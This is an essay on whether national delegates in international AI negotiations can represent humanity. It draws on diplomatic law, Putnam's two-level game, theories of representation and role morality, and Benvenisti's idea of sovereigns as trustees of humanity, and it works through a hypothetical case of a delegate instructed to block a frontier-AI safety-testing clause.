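# Can State Delegates Represent Humanity in AI Negotiations?

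## Who negotiates over AI, and for whom?

In international negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on what states, companies and armed forces may do with the technology. Subjects include weapons that select their own targets, the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and how poorer countries can get computing power and skills. Some talks aim at a treaty, but most aim at something looser, such as a declaration or an agreed channel for reporting accidents.

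The negotiators are delegates, meaning anyone a government sends to speak and decide for a state, whether a diplomat, an official or a minister. Their job is to advance the national interest, which in practice means whatever their government thinks is good for its own state and people. But an AI system can harm or benefit people far from the country that built it, so people everywhere have a stake in what the delegates settle, including those whose own government has little influence in the negotiations or no seat there. To judge whether delegates could represent these people too, it helps to know first how little say delegates have over their own positions.

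### From the ministry to the plenary

Suppose a mid-sized country is preparing for a conference on AI in Geneva. Procedures vary between countries, but the process usually goes roughly as follows. An official in the foreign ministry drafts a position and circulates it. The defence ministry strikes out a sentence that might restrict what it can do, the economy ministry objects to anything that would cost local firms money, and lawyers change "must" to "should". If the ministries cannot agree, the dispute goes to the cabinet. The result is the delegate's instructions, which fix what the delegate may propose, accept or refuse. They typically contain an opening position, a fallback or two, and some red lines.

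The delegate also needs documents showing their authority. Credentials are a letter, usually from the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, naming the people who will represent the country at the meeting. Full powers are a stronger document, designating a person who may negotiate a treaty, adopt its text or commit the state to it. Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out who needs full powers. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can take every step in concluding a treaty without them, because their office gives them the authority. Delegates accredited to a conference can adopt a text there without full powers, but they normally need them to commit their state to it. A treaty adopted at a conference therefore does not yet bind any state.

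Without consulting the capital, the delegate can make only the concessions that the instructions already allow, such as moving to the fallback position, swapping one adjective for another, or dropping a paragraph the capital marked as optional. Beyond that, the delegate has to ask for new instructions or accept the wording *ad referendum*, meaning subject to the capital's approval. Some delegates have more discretion than others. Small missions often get thin instructions on technical subjects, so their diplomats have to guess what the capital would want. Ministers can decide more on the spot, mostly because they helped shape the instructions.

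The plenary, the meeting of all the delegations, comes next. Many forums decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state formally objects. This is slightly weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent, but any single state can still block it. In November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a conference report on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference ended without launching treaty negotiations.

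If negotiators agree on a treaty, each state then decides whether to ratify it, and so take on its obligations. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve the treaty before ratification. Other constitutions require an ordinary parliamentary majority, and some leave most agreements to the executive.

No one outside the country can instruct the delegate at any stage of this process. Diplomatic law likewise has diplomats represent the state that sends them. Under Article 3 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), an embassy's functions include representing the sending state, negotiating with the host government, promoting friendly relations between the two countries, and protecting the interests of the sending state and its nationals "within the limits permitted by international law". The list does not mention third parties, whose interests are covered only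 by those legal limits. The sending state chooses its diplomats, in principle from its own nationals, and can recall them. The host can reject or expel them without giving a reason. Two states may share an ambassador, but the convention has no procedure for anyone other than a state to send one.

The convention covers embassies rather than conference delegations, but the role is much the same, and under Article 5 an embassy's diplomats may also represent their state at international organisations. The convention's central rules had been stable for over 200 years when 81 states met in Vienna to write them down, according to the United Nations' note on the treaty, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*.

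Practitioners describe the job in similar terms. In *Sovereignty, Diplomacy, and Democracy*, the historian of diplomacy Alan Henrikson (2013) recalls asking Stephen Bosworth, then the US Special Representative for North Korea Policy, to whom he reported. Bosworth answered, "I report to the President through the Secretary of State." Shaun Riordan, a former diplomat, writes in the CPD Blog's *What Is a Diplomat?* that diplomats pursue the objectives their government sets, and that peace is one of them only if the government has chosen it. In 2003, British diplomats were trying to win international support for a war with Iraq, not to prevent it.

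### The table at home

Delegates must work within the instructions they receive before the talks and within what their country will accept afterwards. *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), gives the standard account of the second constraint, describing negotiation as a two-level game. A national leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home who can block the deal. A move that makes sense at one table may be foolish at the other. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said he had spent as much time negotiating with Congress and domestic industry and labour as with foreigners.

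Putnam's main tool is the "win-set", the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Amendments aren't allowed because both sides must ratify the same text, so any change reopens the talks. Putnam uses "ratify" broadly. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the programme.

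Suppose states A and B are negotiating how many times a year foreign experts may inspect each country's largest AI data centres. A wants strong checks, and its parliament would ratify any number from 4 to 12. B wants as few inspections as possible, and its parliament would ratify any number from 0 to 6. These win-sets overlap at 4, 5 and 6, so a deal is possible, and the two delegates bargain over which of those numbers to choose.

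Now suppose B's constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and the extra legislators needed will go no higher than 4. The only possible deal is then 4, the lowest number A could accept. B's delegate benefits from having a parliament that is hard to satisfy, and can truthfully say that nothing higher would pass. But if the extra legislators will go no higher than 3, there is no overlap and so no deal, even if both delegates would have been happy with 5.

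A small win-set is thus both a bargaining asset and a danger. American negotiators used theirs as leverage in the Panama Canal talks, when the Secretary of State kept warning the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy "at least sixty-seven senators". The danger is what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and then cannot deliver. This happened after the Kennedy Round of trade talks, when Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up.

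Domestic politics can help international negotiations as well as hinder them. In Putnam's leading case, the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States undertook to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments did nearly everything they had promised. Putnam argues that this was possible because a minority in each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant in public but privately favoured the stimulus. A national position can therefore hide considerable disagreement, and a foreign delegate may have allies in the other government.

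This is only modestly reassuring for people outside both countries. The two-level game includes everyone who can block a deal at home, but someone in a third country who would suffer if B's data centres went wrong has no vote in either parliament. That person's safety affects the outcome, whether 4 inspections, 6 or none, only if somebody in A or B, or in the capital of any other delegation, happens to care about it.

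### Wishes, judgement and a "congress of ambassadors"

So far "represent" has meant what it means in the law: a state names someone, and other states accept that person's acts as the state's own. Political theorists ask more of the word. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats as having set the terms of the modern debate. Pitkin describes a long quarrel between two accounts. On the mandate view, the representative does what the represented want. On the independence view, the representative uses their own judgement of what is good for the represented. (Theorists often call the two figures the "delegate" and the "trustee", which is confusing when the subject is conference delegates.)

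Many positions fall in between. In one, a representative may use some discretion but must consult before doing anything new or controversial, and must then obey or resign. A diplomat is in almost the same situation, except that the mandate comes from a government, which may not want what its people want.

Pitkin argues that a representative must serve the interests of the represented while staying responsive to their wishes, and that a lasting conflict between the two is a sign that something has gone wrong. She imagines going to a financial conference on behalf of a man called Jones, who is bad with numbers. Doing exactly what Jones would do, which is panic and decide badly, would not serve him. But someone who ignored his wishes year after year could hardly claim to be acting in his name.

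Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (November 1774), the classic statement of the independence view, contrasts members of Parliament with diplomats. Burke told the voters that he owed them his judgement as well as his effort, and that he would not take binding instructions from them. He argued that instructions fix the conclusion before the discussion has begun, so that "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", with those who decide perhaps three hundred miles away from the arguments. He described Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a "congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", each an advocate for one side. A member for Bristol therefore had no duty to help the city against the good of the whole nation.

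An AI conference is a congress of ambassadors in almost exactly Burke's sense, because the decisions are made by governments at home that did not hear the arguments in the room. Freeing the delegates from their instructions would not necessarily make the conference more like a parliament. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, pointed out in 2009 that the old debate combines several separate questions: whose judgement representatives rely on, how far the threat of sanctions moves them, and whether they aim at the good of all or the good of a part. A delegate with complete freedom of judgement can still use it to work out what is best for France. Burke could link independence to the general good because he took it for granted that Parliament served a single nation, but whether a conference of states serves a single community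 is in dispute.

Michael Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that representation is first of all a claim. Someone presents a person or body as standing for a group, and the audience may accept or reject this claim. Anyone can make one, whether or not they were elected or appointed. Saward's examples include rock stars, campaigners and anti-globalisation protesters as well as members of parliament. A government can forbid private citizens to negotiate in its name, as the US Congress did with the Logan Act of 1799, but no one has the authority to decide who may claim to speak for humanity. Presidents, company founders and campaign groups all make such claims.

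Saward also distinguishes a group from a claimant's portrayal of it. "Humanity wants safe AI" and "humanity wants the benefits of AI without delay" are both portrayals, and each serves somebody's interests. Saward offers a way to analyse such claims but does not set out to say which deserve acceptance. Deciding that requires testing them, and an audience's applause is not an adequate test because the audience for a speech in Geneva is mostly other delegates.

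### What "humanity" covers, and three tests

Humanity here means all people, including those not yet born, who cannot object to decisions made now. The global common good is what is good for all of them taken together, with nobody's interests discounted because of nationality. Humanity is wider than "all states" because it includes stateless people, minorities at odds with their own government, and the populations of countries not invited to the negotiations.

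Humanity in this sense has no foreign ministry and cannot sign full powers. The nearest thing to a founding act in its name is the preamble of the United Nations Charter, which begins with "We the peoples". As Henrikson notes, the peoples then act through "our respective Governments, through representatives assembled", so even there people take part in world politics through their states.

Pitkin distinguishes three ways of representing someone: being authorised by them, being accountable to them, and acting for them in substance. If we treat humanity as the constituency, each becomes a test of whether a delegate represents it.

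Humanity has no procedure for authorising a delegate, so in the literal sense no delegate has its authorisation. On a more generous reading, people authorise their government and the government authorises the delegate, so a conference of all states would have something like everyone's consent. How far that holds depends on how each government came to power. It also depends on whether many separate authorisations, each to look after one country, can amount to a joint authorisation to look after the world, which is far from obvious.

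A delegate is thoroughly accountable to superiors, who can end a career, but much less accountable to humanity as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two kinds of accountability: being open to punishment and having to explain oneself. It also lists seven accountability mechanisms that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for international actors, including control by superiors, control over money, courts, judgement by peers, and public reputation. Outsiders rely mostly on reputation, which gives them some influence and tends to work best on governments that care about foreign opinion.

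Pitkin regarded authorisation and accountability as formal matters. They determine whether someone holds the position of a representative and whether anyone can call them to account. Only the substantive test, whether the delegate acts for humanity's good, sets a standard for how well they do the job. A delegate can meet that standard without being authorised by humanity or accountable to it. If a government wants strict limits on dangerous AI for purely selfish reasons, its delegate may do everyone a great service, even though nobody abroad asked for it and the delegate has no obligation to continue next year.

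### The forums

Delegates meet over AI in four main forums. The widest is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up for all governments, with companies, academics and civil society also attending. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs and promises that "every country has a seat at the table". The UN Security Council, which has held debates on AI, has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member. Five of its members are permanent and hold a veto (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its member states meet in Geneva under the consensus rule and have discussed autonomous weapons there. The fourth forum is a dialogue between the United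 States and China alone. Its first session took place in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, alongside a separate channel for AI-related incidents.

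## What does a diplomat owe to people outside their own country?

Two fifteenth-century writers gave opposite answers. One was Bernard du Rosier, a French jurist and churchman who finished a short handbook for ambassadors in 1436. Historians generally consider it the first textbook of diplomatic practice in Western Europe, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rosier, Bernard de (1400-1475)* (2018). Du Rosier repeatedly wrote that an ambassador's business is peace and that ambassadors work for the public good, which lawyers of his time took to mean the good of at least all Christendom. He held that a prince must not send them to start wars, stir up rebellion or plot the seizure of another prince's land.

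The law gave ambassadors immunity because they served the general welfare, so an ambassador who came to conspire lost that immunity, and the prince he had offended could put him on trial. Today the host government could only expel him.

The Venetian nobleman and diplomat Ermolao Barbaro also wrote about the office of ambassador, in about 1489–93 according to the encyclopedia entry *Ermolao Barbaro* (2018). He argued that everything an ambassador does, says or even thinks should serve "the preservation and aggrandizement of his own state". In his view, ambassadors must carry out their orders in full, even orders that offend their convictions.

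In the years between the two books, the Italian city-states, which constantly fought one another, began to keep permanent ambassadors in each other's capitals. Barbaro's rule suited them but didn't serve them especially well. In 1494 the ruler of Milan invited a French army into Italy for his own purposes, and within about a decade foreign powers had wrecked the system all the Italian states depended on.

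Under modern diplomatic law, an embassy represents the state that sends it, which is much closer to Barbaro's view than to du Rosier's. But Barbaro stated his rule without justifying it to the people it might hurt. Defences came later, and several of the best come from arguments about lawyers.

### When "it's my job" is a good answer

If a private citizen, to save the neighbours some money, tried to block a rule that would protect thousands of strangers, most people would think badly of that citizen. A diplomat who does the same thing under instructions can answer that it is the job. Philosophers use the term "role morality" for the duties and permissions that come with a position, and they disagree about how much the diplomat's answer excuses.

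The philosopher David Luban studied the answer as lawyers give it. In the crudest version, which Luban calls "my station and its duties" after a phrase of F. H. Bradley's, a worthwhile role settles the matter and the person in it need not look at the consequences of any particular act. Luban thinks only a prig or a monster could live that way, as Wasserman (1990) reports in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, a long review of Luban's book *Lawyers and Justice*. Luban replaces it with a chain of four justifications. For a diplomat, the chain might go like this:

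1. The institution does good. A world of separate states lets peoples govern themselves, and diplomacy helps those states settle disputes without fighting.
2. The institution needs the role. States can't negotiate unless somebody speaks for each of them.
3. The role needs the duty. If delegates ignored their instructions, their promises would be worthless and nobody would bargain with them.
4. The duty requires the act. The instructions are to block a clause, so the delegate blocks it.

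The delegate must still weigh this whole chain against the harm that the act does. In Luban's example, a logistics officer for a famine charity needs trucks from a local boss. She overhears him sending someone to commit a murder that night, and he tells her that she will get no trucks if anyone warns the victim. Many people will starve without the trucks, so the chain can excuse her silence, though it could not excuse an anthropologist in the same village who kept silent for the sake of research.

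Wasserman objects that the chain of justification is only as strong as its weakest link, which is often the first, the justification of the institution itself. Luban thinks ordinary civil litigation has only a pragmatic justification, because nobody has found a better way of settling disputes in a society with our history. Many people would defend the state system in much the same way. But being no worse than the alternatives doesn't excuse an institution for doing much harm to outsiders. Wasserman concedes that such an institution has more value if replacing it would be costly and disruptive, as replacing the state system certainly would be.

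Wasserman also distinguishes between a practice and a single act within it. In the Lake Pleasant case, a man charged with murder told his lawyers about two more victims, teenagers whose families still hoped to find them alive. The lawyers kept quiet. Luban defends them because criminal defence depends on confidentiality. Wasserman answers that it depends on lawyers generally keeping secrets, and that one tip-off to the police would hardly have damaged the practice. Criminal defence would have survived if the lawyers had spoken, whereas the logistics officer did get the trucks by staying silent.

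One disobedient delegate would also do very little damage to diplomacy as a whole. But delegates have a somewhat better excuse for obeying than those lawyers, because they deal with the same small group of counterparts for years. If a delegate accepts something that their government then rejects, other governments will trust that country's next offer less, which may do serious damage to the current talks.

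Some later writers on legal ethics ask for more obedience than Luban does. Simon (2015) describes a group, including Bradley Wendel, Tim Dare and Daniel Markovits, who think a lawyer's concern for justice must give way to the needs of social order. They argue that people disagree deeply about morality and so need shared procedures, which won't work if the professionals who run them keep substituting their own convictions. Inside a country, those procedures include a legislature that can settle a disagreement for everyone and courts that can enforce the result. States disagree at least as deeply as citizens do, but most of these procedures are missing between them, so a delegate's obedience protects much less.

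### Compatriots as an assignment

Even if a role can excuse partiality, we still need a reason why a diplomat's role should favour one country. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Fellow Countrymen* (1988), gives one using the example of a lifeguard. When hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, all of them have a duty to help. But if they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and several people may drown. Appointing a lifeguard avoids this by placing the duty mainly on one person. Hospitals likewise assign each patient a particular doctor, rather than have every doctor spend a little time on every patient.

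Goodin thinks national borders work the same way. Everyone has duties to everyone else in the world, and people can carry them out more effectively if each state takes charge of its own citizens. On this view, a diplomat who defends the interests of French citizens is carrying out France's share of those duties.

Goodin rejects a rival theory that a country is a mutual-benefit society, whose members owe each other more because they all contribute. He argues that countries don't behave that way. Many deny full benefits to guest workers who have contributed for years. They also keep as members severely disabled citizens who will always receive more than they contribute, and most of us are glad they do.

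Under Goodin's theory, states may press their own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone else has an advocate too. If somebody has no advocate, or has one who can't or won't do the job, all states together become responsible for that person. It is then wrong for any state to push its own people's claims hard at that person's expense. Goodin also argues that states with many people and few resources to look after them should get more resources. He concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong".

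Refugees clearly lack an effective advocate in AI negotiations, as do people whose government has no seat or has sent one overworked diplomat with no technical adviser. It is less clear whether people not yet born lack one, since any government could say it speaks for its own future citizens.

Goodin also notes that a government may tax and conscript its own citizens, pollute their air and dam their rivers for the sake of the community, but has no right to impose such burdens on people abroad. Under the conventional rule, a state should not make foreigners worse off, though it has much more freedom to refuse them help. This distinction matters a good deal when the danger comes from the state's own companies.

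### The national interest as a restraint

Hans Morgenthau, perhaps the best-known realist in the study of international politics, defended the national interest on moral grounds. In *Politics Among Nations* (1978), he writes that a government, unlike an individual, may not choose to do justice even if the world perishes, because it would be choosing for everyone in its care. He borrows Abraham Lincoln's distinction between "official duty" and "personal wish" to argue that leaders may wish to see their own values succeed everywhere, but have a duty to think and act in terms of the national interest.

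Morgenthau also thought that governments stay modest when they see every nation, including their own, as pursuing interests. They can then respect other nations' interests while protecting their own. Nearly all nations are tempted to mistake their own aims for the moral purpose of the universe, and governments that give in go on crusades. The Carnegie Council's *Morgenthau and the New Administration* (2009) summarizes his rules for diplomacy, which are to serve national interests, avoid the crusading spirit and pay attention to how others see things. Morgenthau's cautionary example is Neville Chamberlain, whose policies were far worse than Winston Churchill's even though his motives were probably better.

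This is a good reason to be wary of any delegate who claims to speak for humanity, but a much weaker defence of one who blocks a safety rule to save a domestic industry money. Foreigners have to fear that delegate's indifference, not a crusade, and thinking in national interests does little to reduce indifference. Morgenthau himself called the link between interest and the nation state a product of history, and expected it to disappear.

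The American diplomat and historian George Kennan took a similar view in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985). He calls government "an agent, not a principal" and compares it to an attorney, who serves the client's interests, not the client's conscience. He thinks a country's military security, political integrity and welfare need no moral justification, provided its government accepts other countries' security needs as equally legitimate. If it doesn't, it is open to moral criticism.

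Kennan then names two supreme dangers, a major war among industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment, and says that averting them should come before everything else. His first reason is the national interest, because nothing the Soviet Union could do to the United States, short of nuclear war, would be as bad as failing to deal with these dangers. His second reason is moral. He suggests that our greatest moral responsibility, as nations, may be to act as guardians of the planet and the people on it.

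A delegate who works to prevent a danger on that scale serves both the national interest and the global common good. Advanced AI belongs on Kennan's list if it could cause such a catastrophe. The interests of country and humanity conflict more over AI risks that are smaller or that fall mostly on other countries.

### Is a diplomat like a courtroom advocate?

Comparing a diplomat to an attorney is attractive because nobody expects a defence lawyer to be fair to the prosecution. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Arthur Applbaum (2000) doubts that acting for a client excuses as much as people think, even for lawyers. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone is selfish and people cheat their neighbours and dump poison near their homes. In a second country, Roland, people have the same motives, but each of them hires a trustee to pursue their interests and serves as a trustee for someone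 else. The same people suffer the same harms, yet the inhabitants of Roland are proud of their virtue. One trustee, for example, lobbies for a law that lets a client dispose of poisons cheaply at a risk to someone else's health, and believes it would be wrong not to.

If poisoning a neighbour for your own profit is wrong, it is hard to see how doing it for a client could be right. Having promised the client doesn't make it right, because a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force. Applbaum concludes that roles ordinarily can't create permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. According to the review site Jotwell, the first philosophers to write about legal ethics mostly agreed that lawyers must justify themselves in ordinary moral terms.

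The usual reply is that the system as a whole does good when everyone in it is partisan. Applbaum distinguishes three forms of this claim. The strong form is that universal partisanship has better results than universal fairness. The middling form is that if some people are going to be partisan, it is best for everyone to be. The weak form is that the institution only neutralises the damage partisans do. Anyone who defends one of these forms has to explain how the good result comes about and why it permits the particular act in question, since rule-makers may be right to allow acts that are still wrong.

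In a courtroom, each side has a trained advocate, and an impartial judge or jury decides. An international negotiation has no judge. Delegates settle matters by bargaining, so a powerful state can prevail over a weaker one that has a better argument, and under the consensus rule any state can block an agreement without giving a reason.

The middling form survives this best. If other governments send hard bargainers, a country that sends a scrupulously impartial delegate may lose, and that justifies some toughness towards the other bargainers. Their right to refuse a bad deal also gives them some of the protection a judge would, because an agreement is some evidence that every party to it expects to gain. But people with no delegate at the negotiations can't refuse anything. Goodin makes the same point about the law in a footnote, saying that everyone must have a lawyer before attorneys may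 press their clients' cases as hard as they can.

Luban allows full partisanship in criminal defence, and possibly for other poor or vulnerable clients who face powerful institutions, because a zealous advocate makes an unequal contest more even. If the same reasoning applies to diplomacy, a delegate from a small island state would be permitted to push harder for national advantage than a delegate from the United States or China, although in practice the largest states have the most power to do so.

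### "Getting our way"

Some diplomats think the courtroom is the wrong comparison. *Diplomacy, Ethics and the National Interest* (Barder, 2010) looks back on a career that included serving as British ambassador in communist Poland. Barder criticises an old Foreign Office attitude that he finds in the title of *Getting Our Way*, a book by another former ambassador, Christopher Meyer. He quotes with approval a third ambassador, Oliver Miles, who realised while serving in Athens that the person whose agenda was closest to his own was the Greek ambassador in London. Miles concluded that diplomacy is usually about working with the other side to get the best for both.

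That works when interests are compatible, but Barder is more interested in what happens when they conflict. He spent seven years in the Colonial Office, where officials learned to treat the interests of the colonial peoples as paramount, above Britain's. In the Foreign Office, by contrast, he says you could argue against an immoral proposal because it wouldn't work or because someone might find out, but hardly ever because it was wrong.

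In Warsaw in 1986, Barder and some fellow ambassadors gave moral support to Solidarity, the banned trade union. They could have called this a long-term British interest, but Barder admits that their real purpose was to help ordinary Poles. He wonders whether British taxpayers were paying him to do that, and finds no comfortable answer.

Barder's clearest example is a request for British aid to build a dam in an African country. The dam would create thousands of jobs for British workers and please the African government. Economists at Britain's aid ministry think the same money would save more lives if spent on clinics and rural hospitals. The traditional Foreign Office would back the dam, but Barder prefers the clinics. He says diplomats, like everyone else, should seek the greatest good of the greatest number regardless of nationality, though in practice they will probably give their fellow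 citizens "a degree of priority".

This is du Rosier's position in utilitarian form. Barder asserts it more than he argues for it. He sees no basis for exempting diplomats from the rule, but a defender of partiality would cite an assigned responsibility, like the lifeguard's, as a basis. He also leaves open how much priority to give, which can decide a case.

Between serving one's own state and serving humanity lies a third possibility, which is to serve the system of states. Barder opens his article with John Sawers, a former British ambassador to the UN, who told the Iraq Inquiry that Britain's mission there had been promoting "a global system which was in everybody's interest". (With its veto, Britain presumably did well out of that system too.)

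Hedley Bull had developed this idea into a theory in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), arguing that states form a society with some common interests and rules, and that diplomats are custodians of the idea of that society. Adam Watson, a scholar and former British diplomat, called the corresponding motive *raison de système*, the belief that states benefit from making the system work. A delegate with this motive would deal honestly, avoid humiliating an opponent, and hesitate to wreck a conference that everyone will need again next year. This is a real duty to outsiders, but it is owed to their governments. States can maintain excellent relations while doing nothing for the people they neglect, and Bull himself considered order among human beings more important than order among states.

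### Diplomats and ministers

Barder isn't sure that ministers would follow his internationalist rule, because they depend on domestic voters to stay in office. Ministers also write, or help write, the instructions that diplomats receive. Having been instructed may partly excuse a diplomat, but a minister can claim that excuse only for a cabinet decision they opposed.

Ministers can offer a different defence, that voters chose them to look after the country. This defence is fairly good in a democracy but poor where nobody voted, and even at its best it justifies their choices only to the people who could vote. Winning office also doesn't settle how ministers should use it. Siegel (2018) argues in *Sustaining Collective Self-Governance and Collective Action* that American presidents and members of Congress need a role morality of their own, with limits on their discretion beyond those in the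 law. Siegel writes about the American constitution, but elected officials who owe restraint to their own political system might also owe some to people outside it.

The difference is less sharp in practice than it sounds. According to Barder, diplomats conduct most daily business between governments without specific instructions, and other diplomats in the capital write most of the instructions they do receive. A foreign ministry official who drafts a red line for a minister to approve shares responsibility for it.

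### An instruction to block a clause

Suppose a draft treaty includes a clause requiring AI companies to test each new frontier model for the ability to break into power grids and banks, and to fix any problem before release. A delegate's government, which expects the clause to cost the country's companies $50 million a year, has told the delegate to block it. The delegate's technical adviser thinks the clause would prevent about $600 million of damage a year, 5 percent of it at home and the rest abroad. The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a rich country with well-defended networks.

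The clause would cost the delegate's country $50 million and prevent $30 million of damage there, so blocking it would serve the national interest. But it would also prevent $570 million of damage abroad, giving the world as a whole a net gain of $550 million. Someone who gives a foreigner's loss a weight of *w*, where a compatriot's loss counts as 1, should support the clause if 30 + 570*w* is more than 50, which means *w* is above about 0.035. A delegate could therefore value foreigners at a twentieth of compatriots and still want the clause. Barder's degree of priority for compatriots can hardly be strong enough to justify blocking it.

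The delegate can comply, as Barbaro would insist. The "my station" view also requires compliance. It implies that Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris in Applbaum's book, did nothing wrong by serving Louis XVI for years and then, with the same professional detachment, executing one defeated faction after another for the Revolution. On Luban's account, the delegate has to weigh the value of reliable diplomacy against $570 million of damage abroad, and the excuse for complying looks weak unless disobedience would badly hurt the talks.

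For Goodin, it matters who suffers the damage. If most of it falls on France and Japan, they have capable delegates who can bargain for the clause. The case for blocking is much weaker if the damage falls on countries with no leverage or no seat. It is weaker still if the dangerous models come from the delegate's own country, because then the government is protecting a source of harm to foreigners, whatever its legal duties. Morgenthau gives the delegate the strongest defense, since the clause is a net loss to the country. Even so, he would expect the government to consider how others will react and to admit that it is protecting its companies. Kennan's condition is harder to meet, because the countries that rely on the power grids plainly need them for their security.

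A delegate may also argue that refusing is pointless because their government would send someone more obedient. Applbaum says this argument may be true but doesn't justify much.

Arguing with their own government is the one course open to diplomats that almost everyone can accept. In du Rosier's day an ambassador might wait weeks for new instructions, and du Rosier thought the wait worthwhile, whereas now a phone call is enough. Barder thinks a good diplomat should try to change policy as well as obey it, and that even an honourable failure may earn some credit. According to a 2013 article in The Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for American diplomats, a diplomat should present the government's position firmly to foreigners, then report their response objectively and advise honestly, even when the government would prefer not to hear it. This also reduces some of the harm Burke saw in binding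 instructions, because the people who decide learn what was argued in the negotiations.

But officials who candidly contradict the official line risk "adverse consequences", according to The Foreign Service Journal. It cites John Service and John Paton Davies, who were driven out of the US Foreign Service in the McCarthy era for reporting accurately on China. Barder's experience suggests that the delegate should start with arguments about national interest. The delegate could say that the $30 million looks too low, or that other governments will retaliate, and perhaps find allies in a ministry that always wanted the clause. If the figures are right and nobody retaliates, the delegate can only argue that blocking the clause would be wrong.

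Using discretion is tempting because, under the consensus rule, the delegate could let the clause through by saying nothing. Milder forms are easier to defend, such as objecting to the wording but not the principle, asking for time, or hinting to a friendly delegation at a version the capital could accept. Shinar (2013), in *Dissenting from Within*, argues that deliberate resistance by public officials is pervasive and unavoidable, and that the structures meant to secure obedience make it easier. This doesn't establish when such resistance is right.

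Applbaum rejects two models of the official, the obedient servant and the "catch-me-if-you-can" entrepreneur. He argues that dissenting officials must judge how serious the injustice is, and whether the people giving the orders have legitimate authority over the matter and legitimate reasons for what they want. Then they must choose between persuasion, incentives and deception. Hinting at an acceptable version is persuasion, at least if the delegate would be willing to tell the government about it. Pretending to have objected is deception, and a delegate of an elected government would need a very strong case for it. A delegate of a dictatorship owes the government less obedience but runs far greater risks. In either case, what the delegate gains by deception may not last, because the government can disown the text or decline to ratify it, and other governments will then trust the delegation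 less.

The last option is to resign. Montaigne, whom Applbaum quotes, thought that public life requires some vicious acts, and that people too weak to stomach them should leave them to "more obedient and suppler people". Resigning spares the delegate from blocking the clause but does not by itself help anyone abroad, since the successor will block it. A resignation helps outsiders mainly by provoking public protest. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line dismissed Cox. The public outcry soon forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

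A dispute over one clause in Geneva is unlikely to cause an outcry like that. Three American diplomats resigned over the Iraq war in early 2003, and even on such a public matter their resignations had no visible effect on policy. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the British cabinet over the war with a speech to Parliament that got far more attention, but the invasion still began three days later.

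## Does international law make states answerable to humanity?

If a government had a legal duty to the people abroad whom a safety clause would protect, a delegate ordered to block that clause could object on legal as well as moral grounds.

States already have some duties that benefit foreigners, such as the duty not to send refugees back to persecution. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters killed British sailors, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. But these duties cover particular subjects, and a state often owes them to other states rather than to the people affected. No treaty places a general duty on governments to consider how their decisions affect everyone else.

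Some legal scholars argue that a general duty exists anyway, as part of sovereignty itself. Their theory is called the trusteeship of humanity. A trustee holds property or power for somebody else's benefit, as a bank might manage an orphan's inheritance. On this theory, states hold their powers partly for the benefit of people outside their borders.

### Two hundred families in one building

The idea that states are answerable to humanity is centuries old, but the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti gave it its current form. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he writes that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but is now more like owning a small apartment in a tower with two hundred families and no way to move out. A government that regulates its own banks or software companies affects people in distant countries who cannot vote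 for it and whose own governments may have no influence over it.

Benvenisti doesn't conclude that a world authority should take over. Because states will go on making most of the important decisions, he wants the duties to fall on them. Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about the article, gives three grounds:

- **Self-determination.** Peoples govern themselves so that they can control their own lives. If foreign governments make many of the decisions that shape those lives, self-government at home no longer gives people that control.
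- **Equal moral worth.** A government may treat foreigners differently from citizens, but since they matter equally as human beings, it has to be able to justify the difference.
- **Shared ownership of the earth.** The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps other people out of part of it owes them an explanation.

The argument from self-determination fits AI best, because most of the companies building frontier AI are American or Chinese and almost everyone else has to live with what those two governments allow. The argument from shared ownership fits less well because it was made for land and rivers. Nobody took AI models from a common stock, though companies did train them on the writing of people all over the world.

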